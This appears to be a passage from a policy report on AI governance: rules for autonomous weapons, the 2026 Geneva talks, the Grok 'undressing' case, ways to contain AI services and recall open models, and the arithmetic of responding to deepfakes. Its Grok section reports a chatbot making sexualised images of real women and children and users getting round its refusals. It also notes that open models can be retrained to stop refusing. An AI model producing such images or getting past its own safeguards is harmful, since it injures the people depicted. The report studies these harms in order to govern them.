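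Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), mainly to cover encounters in the air and at sea. Countries would agree on rules of behaviour and share information about their systems, which would reduce accidents and doubts about whether people had intended a machine's actions. The rules would have to be simple enough for engineers to program.

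Agreed rules for uncrewed boats should work better than the 1972 agreement in one respect, since software will usually follow a rule that an angry captain might ignore. But they could work worse in situations the programmers did not foresee, where a captain could improvise but an uncrewed boat may do something dangerous without breaking any rule. Opponents could also study the rules and exploit them, for example by crowding a boat that always gives way.

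The most serious objection, as with the AI incident channel, is that states could excuse attacks as malfunctions. A government whose ship had been sunk would have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing if the other state's explanation was true. The Indian case shows that even an honest government can get the cause wrong at first.

An agreement could reduce this risk by attaching consequences to the excuse of a malfunction. It could require a state to pay for the damage whether or not anyone intended it, as space law already does for damage on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to prove carelessness, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. The agreement could also require a state that blames a malfunction to withdraw the system until it has shown the other side a fix. A government might accept losing the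 use of a system once for a valuable attack, but it could hardly do so repeatedly.

### The Geneva talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At the end of their conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an "international instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the decision uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate",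 as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Stronger versions had been proposed a few weeks earlier. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but a majority can't override objections in the Geneva talks.

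The United States wanted voluntary norms rather than a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate also said at a preparatory meeting in September that these weapons could make it easier to comply with the laws of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. In March, ThePrint carried a Reuters report that the United States and Russia both considered existing law sufficient.

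Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, but supporters of new rules argue that its drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The gap is clearer for accidents between armed forces, because the laws of war don't require an army to stand down a weapon after an unplanned exchange of fire, or to tell its rival that nobody ordered the attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward. Both reactions are understandable. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the current talks without American or Russian consent, as others did for landmines in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out some of the armies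 most likely to use them. Continuing the current talks would be slower and would give both countries a veto over the result, but it would keep them involved.

### Does the draft require anyone to report an incident?

The December 2025 draft came close to imposing a duty to investigate. It said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

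Even that duty was narrow. The mechanisms were internal, so a state would not have had to tell the victim's government or any international body. The duty also covered only possible violations of the law, so a state might not have had to investigate if two uncrewed boats destroyed each other by mistake. The draft did not mention near misses.

The paragraph then became weaker. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three further drafts before the group's final report. In the last week of talks, Ukraine argued that states already have a customary duty to maintain effective investigation mechanisms and that this is not purely an internal matter, according to an automatic UN transcript (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). On 3 September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a shorter paragraph that he said did not dictate countries'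 internal matters or interfere in them, according to another UN transcript.

The words "investigation" and "reporting" had gone. That afternoon, Britain's delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer explained what the mechanisms were for. The United Nations transcript of the session also shows a dispute about the verb:

| Country | Preferred wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | States "must" ensure effective mechanisms | To guarantee accountability |
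| United States | States "need to" | It does not consider this an existing legal duty |
| Russia | States "are encouraged to" | These are national decisions |

Britain and South Korea supported the American wording. Russia did not, and the chair moved on without settling the matter. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

The American position is the most important of the three. If states have no legal duty even to maintain a mechanism for dealing with such incidents, they are unlikely to accept a duty to warn other countries about them. A less ambitious rule might have a better chance in the next two years. States could promise to notify the other side within hours when one of their autonomous weapons fires without an order, and leave for later whether the firing was legal. Sending the notice would not be an admission of a crime, and if it prevented retaliation, the sender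 would benefit as much as the recipient.

Access to evidence will be harder to agree on. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey, whose Kargu-2 drone was at the centre of the dispute over Libya, had also asked that a state's duty to suppress violations apply only within its own territory. That limit would do little about a drone exported for use in a war abroad.

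## Stopping a harmful AI service or model in many countries

Territorial limits also hindered governments in January 2026, when they tried to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people. Its users and victims were all over the world, but each regulator could act only for its own country.

### The Grok case

Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Users of the social network X, which Musk also controls, could ask Grok to alter a photograph of anyone, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Grok typically refused to make nude images, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but it would put people in revealing clothes. Users soon used it to do this to photographs of women and children.

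Estimates of the scale vary. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, based on a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. This is an average over 24 hours, which TechSpot dates to 5 and 6 January, although people often treat it as the peak. The count doesn't show how many of the people in the images had consented.

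Counts over longer periods give higher rates. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 11,400 an hour.

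| Date | Governments, regulators and courts | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | – | Launch the feature |
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing | – |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X to explain itself by the 9th | – |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | – |
| 9 January | – | Limit the feature on X to paying users and reply to Ofcom |
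| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | – |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | – |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Announce wider restrictions |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | – |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens a case, and French police search X's Paris offices | – |
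| 23 February | 61 privacy authorities issue a joint statement | – |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing Dutch residents | – |

Under the restrictions of 14 January, X stopped Grok worldwide from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in pictures.

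The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) asks companies for safeguards, quick removal and extra protection for children. It does not name X or Grok, and the signatories promise only that they "aim to share information" about their approaches. No authority from the United States, Indonesia or Malaysia signed it.

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator has narrowed its case to illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some users who hadn't proved their age could see pornography on X, but it set that part of the case aside after X fixed the problem. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the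 EU case, which concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok. The evidence on this looks bad for X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

Oregon and Virginia filed new cases in November against SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The company replied that it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections after users had worked to get around them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

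### Was the problem coordination or enforcement?

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* faults the lack of a channel for governments to respond together. It proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when a harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign agreements requiring each to respond within its own powers.

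Faster notice would have added little in this case. Grok posted the images publicly, so regulators didn't need xAI to report them. By 5 January, a week after the launch, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Ofcom contacted X the same day. Just Security concedes that the major jurisdictions responded within days.

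Privacy regulators also had a standing working group in their international association, the Global Privacy Assembly. The group coordinated the joint statement, but the statement came out 56 days after the launch and 40 days after X's main restrictions.

The proposed duty to respond is more promising than the exchange of data. If a dozen governments had jointly demanded a worldwide stop in the first week, X might have found it harder to offer a paywall first and country-by-country limits later. But even if officials had escalated the case, as they should have under the stress test's criteria, no international body could have ordered X to switch anything off.

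Weak enforcement explains more of what went wrong. X changed the feature 16 days after launching it, before any regulator had fined it over Grok. Investigations, blocks and bad publicity all came in the same fortnight, so it is hard to tell which worked. The changes were also incomplete. Reuters reporters later got Grok to make sexualised images even after telling it that the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026).

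Enforcement has been slow partly because due process requires Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before it can fine the company. Ofcom says this typically takes months. Another reason is a gap in the law that better coordination with other countries wouldn't have closed. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because British law mostly covers material that users share with each other or find by searching.

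European regulators also face political pressure from Washington. The US government has joined Musk's challenge to a separate €120 million EU fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The Dutch case suggests that going to court may be faster than waiting for regulators. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, sued after concluding that regulators were too slow (Jahangir, 2026). The judge doubted that X's safeguards worked and threatened penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. The ruling still came 87 days after the launch. The cap is also small compared with Grok's legal risks, which SpaceX valued at more than €460 million before its stock market listing.

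The ruling is unusually far-reaching because its protection depends on where the victim lives. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that because Grok doesn't check where victims live, it can no longer offer the feature anywhere. A court in another country might not enforce the ruling that way. Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, protects people in Britain from seeing illegal content and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see.

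On 2 December, an EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect. It covers tools made for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules when it hasn't fully enforced those it has. The ban may still help, because it is easier for a regulator to test whether a tool undresses people in images than to prove that a company's risk assessment was inadequate.

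### Ways to contain a service

| Measure | Who can do it | How users get round it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature | The company, sometimes under a court order | Use another version of the service or a rival | Harmless uses stop too |
| Suspend accounts | The company | Open new accounts | Innocent users may lose access |
| Limit access by country | The company | Appear to be in another country | Victims remain exposed to users elsewhere |
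| Remove the app from stores | Apple and Google | Use the website or an app they already have | Users may miss security updates |
| Block the service on networks | Internet providers, on the orders of a government or court | Route their traffic through another country | Lawful speech disappears too |
| Withdraw the model | The company that runs it | Switch to another model | Businesses that built products on it lose them |

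Switching off the harmful feature is usually the best first step because it works worldwide and leaves the rest of the service running. The shutdown has to cover every version of the feature. X's first restriction applied only to people who didn't pay, so it reduced the number of users but left the tool available to subscribers.

X at first focused more on punishing users. In early January, its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Suspensions deter people who value their accounts, but a suspended user can open a new one in minutes. Prosecution is a stronger threat, but it depends on the company giving investigators enough information. Harrison Dupré reports that xAI sends tips about child abuse images to the US clearing house for such tips, but that more than 90% have been useless because they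 lacked key details.

Country-by-country limits work badly for deepfakes because the victim and the user may be in different countries. If X blocks a kind of image in Britain, someone in another country can still make one of a British woman and send it to her employer.

App stores have considerable power over access to an app because most people won't look for it elsewhere. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their stores. Removal would also have cut new users off from a major social network, while people who already had the app could have kept using it.

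Network blocks are even blunter. Indonesia and Malaysia quickly blocked Grok, but people there could still reach it through X or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Both governments lifted the blocks within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards. In Britain, Ofcom would have to ask a court for a block, and the court could also order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with the platform. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on free expression. Cutting off payments seems a better second step than a block, because it puts pressure on the company while users can still read and post.

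### Models that nobody can recall

All of these measures depend on a company running the model or controlling access to it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend accounts or switch off features in copies that other people run. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. People with modest skills can retrain many open models so that they stop refusing requests.

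In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse. He urged websites to stop distributing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible. The company Runway took down its official copy in August 2024, but by then other people had copied the model and could keep using and sharing it.

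Popular language models are just as hard to recall. Blaise Metreweli of MI6 called releasing a model for download "a one-way door". Lin reports that Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. One user can download a model many times, so this isn't the number of people who have it, but there are clearly too many copies to trace.

Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before release. Metreweli wants independent evaluators to test the most advanced models at that stage. For an open-weight model, the testers should also try to remove its safeguards, since some users will. The developer could then offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious misuse appears. Testing won't catch everything, because people later combine models with new tools. A developer in another country may also skip the tests.

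If testers find that a model is good at breaking into hospital software, the developer can warn the software's makers and the hospitals before releasing the model. Metreweli has similarly asked developers to give defenders priority. It is harder to warn the people an image model could be used against, since they include anyone with a photograph online. Developers could sensibly start with schools, victim helplines and platforms.

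Stronger defences, such as fixing a security flaw in a hospital's systems, help whether an attacker uses an open or a closed model. Platforms can use hashes to block copies of known abusive images, but this doesn't work on a new image until someone reports it. In September, Ofcom told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

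### The case for open release

Defenders of open release point out that researchers can examine an open model directly, which helps them find its flaws. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to a foreign company, and a small business can adapt one without paying for each use. Part of the appeal is that nobody can recall the model, so no company or foreign government can suddenly cut off the people who depend on it. Metreweli herself credits Chinese laboratories with spreading accessible AI across regions and industries.

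Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. The Grok case supports part of this argument. Grok is a closed service, yet in Oh's sample it produced about 85 times as many sexualised images an hour as the other leading websites combined. Its huge audience and ease of use probably mattered more than whether anyone could download the model. But X could restrict Grok within days once it decided to, an option the maker of an open model wouldn't have had.

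The marginal risk differs greatly between models. A translation model adds little to what criminals can already do, so its developer has little reason to delay publishing it. A delay of several months seems reasonable for a model that can break into computer systems better than anything already available, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems and the developer can still publish the model later.

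## How speed and false alarms limit a warning

A developer can hold back a risky model for months while defenders prepare. But once someone posts a faked recording, more people see it with every hour spent checking it. Platforms can act faster by skipping the check, but they will then wrongly remove or label genuine recordings more often.

### What delay costs

Let *D* be the total delay, in hours, between the moment a fake appears and the moment someone acts on it:

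*D* = time to detect + time to verify + time to decide + time to notify + time to act

Let *h* be the half-life, the number of hours in which the flow of new views falls by half. A post that gains 1,000 views an hour at the start then gains 500 an hour after *h* hours and 250 an hour after 2*h* hours. Adding up all the views that come after *D* and dividing by the post's total gives a simple result:

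share of views still preventable = 2^(−*D*/*h*)

If views have a half-life of six hours, a response after three hours can prevent at most 71% of them (2^(−0.5)), and a response after 24 hours can prevent at most 6% (2^(−4)). Both figures assume that the response stops every later view, which a label doesn't do.

The five times add up, so an hour saved on getting a signature shortens the response as much as an hour saved on forensic analysis. Average delays can be misleading. A team that always takes 24 hours prevents 6% of views, while a team that takes one hour on half its cases and 47 hours on the other half has the same average delay but prevents about 45%. Handling some cases very quickly is therefore better than handling all of them at the same moderate speed, provided the team picks the right cases to speed up.

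### How long posts keep their audience

Researchers have measured half-lives on three large platforms. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked about 5,000 posts on X, then called Twitter, and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. A typical Facebook post gets half of its likes, comments and shares within three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, found a median half-life of six hours across more than 48,000 videos. National averages ranged from four hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia.

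The table gives the share of views still preventable on each platform.

| Platform | Half-life | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 79.5 minutes | 59% | 21% | 2% | Almost none |
| Facebook | 3 hours | 79% | 50% | 16% | 0.4% |
| YouTube news | 6 hours | 89% | 71% | 40% | 6% |

In Ireland's 2025 presidential election, Meta took an average of eight hours to respond to a flag. Even if someone had flagged a typical Facebook post the moment it appeared, only about 16% of its audience would not yet have seen it when Meta responded. The X and Facebook data are from 2023, and the platforms may have since changed how they recommend posts. None of the three studies covers TikTok.

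The formula understates the value of late responses, because real posts keep gaining views for longer than it predicts. The study found that 16.5% of engagement with Facebook posts came after two days, when a three-hour half-life would leave almost no audience. On X, about a third of posts gained more than 10% extra views between their first and third days. Pfeffer and colleagues found that new views there fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the post's age, which means a steep drop followed by a slow decline. However, *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that this rule did not fit view counts over several days.

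Measurements of actual removals are discouraging. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Facebook's removals prevented only 24–30% of the engagement the removed posts would have had if left up. Most of those posts were spam, so the figure for election fakes may differ. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook waited nearly a week before it began removing older posts. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that those removals prevented less than 1% of predicted future engagement.

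Much of the delay may come before anyone raises an alarm. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses platforms' reports to the EU to estimate how long illegal content stayed online in 2024. The average ranged from six days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube, where most of the cases were copyright violations. But the platforms typically report acting within 24 hours of being notified.

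### Copies and reposts

The formula describes a single post, but a successful fake spreads through many. Suppose a video with a six-hour half-life would get 10,000 views, and a copy on another platform would get another 10,000. Removing the original after three hours prevents about 7,100 views, which is 71% of the original's views and 35% of the combined total. With ten such copies, removing only the original prevents 6% of the combined total, about the same share as removing a single post after 24 hours.

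Reposts can also make removal more valuable than the formula suggests, because a post that has been removed can't prompt new ones. In *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content?*, Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) estimate that moderation after 24 hours can still reduce the harmful posts that a post prompts by up to 50%. When each post prompts more than one other on average, views of the fake grow, and it has no half-life until it runs out of new people to reach.

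It may be better to estimate a half-life for the whole story. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled what would happen if a platform removed every post about a false story. Removal within 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, and removal after four hours cut them by 55.6%. The simple formula gives almost the same results (93% and 57%) with a half-life of five hours, nearly four times that of a single post on X. This gives officials more time than the table suggests, but only if the platform can find every copy, which the researchers call a generous assumption.

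### Why most alarms are false

Platforms can't trust their detectors enough to act on alarms automatically, mainly because harmful items are rare. This makes speed more of a problem. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A person then spends 20 minutes reviewing each alarm, and confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

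| Stage | Harmful items | Harmless items | Total | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Passed by the human check | 85.5 | 50 | 135.5 | 63% |

The human check raises the share of correct alarms from 8% to 63%, but about 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful items still get through. The check takes 363 hours of work. Ten people would need about 36 hours, by which time a video with a six-hour half-life has less than 2% of its views still to come. A hundred people could finish in under four hours.

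The share of alarms that are right follows from three numbers:

share right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all items that are harmful), *s* is the share of harmful items the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the same detector figures to deepfake calls. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 48% when one call in 100 is an attack to less than 1% when one in 10,000 is.

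A developer who wants more trustworthy alarms should usually work on *f* first. If the detector in the example caught every harmful item, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting *f*, the rate of wrong flags, from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. Raising the base rate also helps. If fact-checkers sent the detector only files they already found suspicious, and 30% of those were fake, about 97% of its alarms would be right, assuming it was as accurate on these harder files.

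Test results can hide how often a detector raises false alarms. In the test set of *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, so a program that calls every image fake is right 79% of the time, despite falsely flagging every real one. Combining several detectors doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combined detector with one of its components and found that the combination had over nine times as many false positives. The paper calculated that if 1% of images were synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's alarms would be right, compared with 13% of the combination's.

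The 63% figure assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice, heavy compression can mislead both, and a checker who knows that software has flagged a file may be more likely to call it fake. If checkers confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 5%, only 22% of the remaining alarms would be right.

The accuracy assumed for the human check is also too high for untrained people. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted about 27% of manipulated clips as real and rejected about 12% of genuine ones. With those error rates, 36% of the alarms that pass the check would be correct. Trained analysts should do better, particularly if they look for other evidence, such as a second recording of the same speech.

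### When to act on uncertain evidence

Officials and platforms often have to act before they are sure. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *B* the harm that a correct response averts, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

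act when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

For example, a response that averts nine times as much harm as a false alarm costs is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10%.

Suppose the harm from leaving a fake video alone is 100 units. Removing it at once averts all 100, while a label averts 28, roughly in line with the effect of fact-checkers' labels on belief in experiments. Wrongly removing a genuine recording just before a vote might cost 150 units, and wrongly labelling one might cost 7. These costs are invented for illustration. *B* also shrinks as people watch the video, so the probability needed for action rises with time. With a six-hour half-life and fixed costs, the thresholds are:

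| Action | Immediately | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the video | 20% | 33% | 80% |
| Remove the video | 60% | 75% | 96% |

A raw alarm from the detector in the example has an 8% chance of being right, which justifies neither labeling the video nor removing it. An alarm that has passed the human check has a 63% chance. If the check took six hours, that chance would be high enough to justify a label but not removal. The rule compares each action only with doing nothing. When several actions are available, the platform should choose the one with the largest expected gain, which can be a label even if removal also passes the test.

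Labels may avert less harm in practice than in experiments. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that users' notes on X reduced later growth in views by 13.5% but total views by only 5.5%. The notes might also change what readers believe, which view counts don't measure.

The chance of error that justifies standing down a weapon can vary widely. For an uncrewed patrol boat in peacetime, a false alarm means a missed patrol or, at worst, a lost boat, while a correct alarm may prevent a deadly clash. If the clash would be 100 times as bad as the false alarm, the boat should stand down whenever there is more than a 1% chance that it is about to fire by mistake. The threshold can be much higher for an air-defence battery that protects 200 people from an incoming missile. If holding fire would save the two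 crew of a friendly jet but lose all 200 lives in a real attack, the battery should hold fire only when the chance that the target is friendly exceeds 200/202, or 99%. No stand-down rule can make that choice safe, so the commander needs better identification of aircraft beforehand.

People will disagree about *B* and *C*, especially when free speech is among the costs. A platform may also use its own costs rather than society's. If a law fines it for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing lawful ones, it has a reason to remove posts on weak evidence. Truong and colleagues recount that France's Constitutional Council struck down the strict removal deadlines of the 2020 Avia law over concerns about freedom of expression. They recommend removing posts quickly only in obvious cases, and making the others less visible while staff check them.

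### Flooding and last-minute attacks

Attackers can use up the checkers' time. Ten people who each need 20 minutes per item can check 30 items an hour. If an attacker submits 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 30 every hour, and after 12 hours a new item waits 12 hours to be checked. If the item's views have a half-life of six hours, only 25% of them are still preventable by then. The attacker's items needn't persuade anyone, and software can produce them much faster than people can check them. Operation Overload's messages to fact-checkers seem to work partly this way.

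Checkers can limit the damage by grouping copies and starting with items that are spreading fast. In the Facebook study, the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of all engagement, so a team that could identify those posts early would have far fewer posts to check. The team could also check the newest items first, since they have the most views still to come. Attackers may then try to bury a damaging fake under newer submissions, so the team shouldn't sort by age alone.

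A system that relies on volunteers can also be flooded with votes. X shows a user's note on a misleading post only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

Attackers can also time a fake for the last hours before people act on it. Ho and colleagues define a "decision margin" as the time between an intervention and the moment the target can act on the deception, which in an election is when a person votes. If a fake with a six-hour half-life appears six hours before polls close, only half of its eventual views come by then. A three-hour response can prevent about 41% of those views, and a six-hour response prevents none. If the fake had appeared days earlier, a three-hour response could have prevented 71% of its views.

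An attacker who waits until just before the vote reaches a smaller audience, and many people may already have voted. That may be why some campaigns start well before the vote. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported such a campaign on 23 October, 11 days before the US midterms, and said that US intelligence blamed Russia. Five days later, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, described videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. Both reports came early enough for journalists and campaigns to respond, whereas a recording released on the final morning would leave them much less time.

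### How false alarms reduce trust

Each false alarm can also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Studies have found that 72% to 99% of patient monitor alarms are false, and nurses become slower to respond or turn the monitors down. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Later surveys of how residents respond to warnings have had less consistent results, and tsunami warnings have remained useful despite many false alarms.

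Small losses of trust add up over repeated false alarms. Suppose 80% of voters heed the first warning about a fake, and each false alarm causes 5% of those still listening to stop. After ten false alarms, only 48% would heed the next warning. The cost *C* should therefore include the harm that later warnings will fail to prevent, so an election authority should set a higher threshold if it expects to issue many warnings than if it expects to issue only one.

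Careful wording can reduce the damage from a mistaken warning. An authority can say "We have not been able to confirm this recording" instead of "this recording is fake", so that its statement stays true if the recording proves genuine. If it then publishes what it finds, voters can judge its record. But people would learn to ignore provisional warnings if there were too many of them.

### Preparing the response in advance

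Preparation mostly shortens the last three parts of *D*. Suppose an election authority takes 24 hours to respond to a fake: four to detect it, six to verify it, five to decide what to do, two to notify the platform, and seven to get the platform to act. If officials agree beforehand on who decides, what evidence the platform needs and what each side will do, they might cut the last three steps from 14 hours to two. The total would fall to 12 hours, and with a six-hour half-life, the preventable share would rise from 6% to 25%. Detection and verification would still take ten hours, so plans and drills can't remove all of the delay.

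A platform can also prevent many views by reducing a recording's distribution while it is still being verified. If a platform cut the flow of new views by 80% from hour 3 and removed the recording at hour 12, it would prevent about 62% of the views, compared with 25% if it took no action until hour 12. If the recording is genuine, the platform has withheld it from part of its audience for nine hours, which is a serious drawback on election day but probably acceptable a week earlier. Goldstein and colleagues also recommend research into slowing the spread of posts.

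### Warning voters before a fake appears

Warning voters before they see a fake avoids the delay altogether. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in 2022 with short YouTube advertisements that explained common manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and false choices. When quizzed within about a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques than people who hadn't seen the advertisements. The effect was small, but it appeared outside a laboratory, and a campaign can reach millions of people cheaply. The study didn't test whether people rejected a real election fake.

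More specific information can also help. John Carey and colleagues reported in 2025 that telling people in the United States and Brazil how officials protect elections increased their confidence in the vote and reduced their belief in false claims of fraud. Such facts are easy to prepare because the same false claims about voting machines and ballots return at almost every election.

General warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos without helping them recognise fake ones, as John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 with political videos. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with games that teach people about misinformation, and similarly found that players mostly became more suspicious of all news instead of better at telling true from false.

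Election authorities should therefore warn about a specific trick and give voters a way to check for it. Before the German state elections of 2026, for example, officials and researchers could warn about fake videos with stolen media logos. Voters who see such a video can look for it on the broadcaster's website, where they will find it if it is genuine. A general warning such as "Beware of deepfakes" gives them no such way to recognise a real recording.

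### Using AI to sort alarms

AI can reduce the work that slows down human checkers, and X already uses it at scale. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe a program, built by their employer, that selects posts, researches them and proposes notes. Human raters still decide which notes X shows. In June 2026, the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. When the program and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the program's note came first 60% of the time.

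The system also shows the trade-off between speed and certainty. Posts enter its smallest feed only after several users have asked for a note, so a larger share of them deserve one, but their median age is about ten hours. Posts enter the largest feed on much weaker signs of a problem, and their median age is about three hours. A post with X's median half-life still has about 20% of its views to come after three hours and less than 1% after ten. Many of the posts that users ask about probably keep drawing views for longer, but the largest feed still gives a note much more time to help.

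The program discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed before writing anything, to keep the feed manageable. This removes about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which human writers produced successful notes. That is probably a good trade-off for routine misinformation, because people can still write notes on the discarded posts. But a system should have a separate way for a candidate or election official to demand a human check of a recording that might decide an election.

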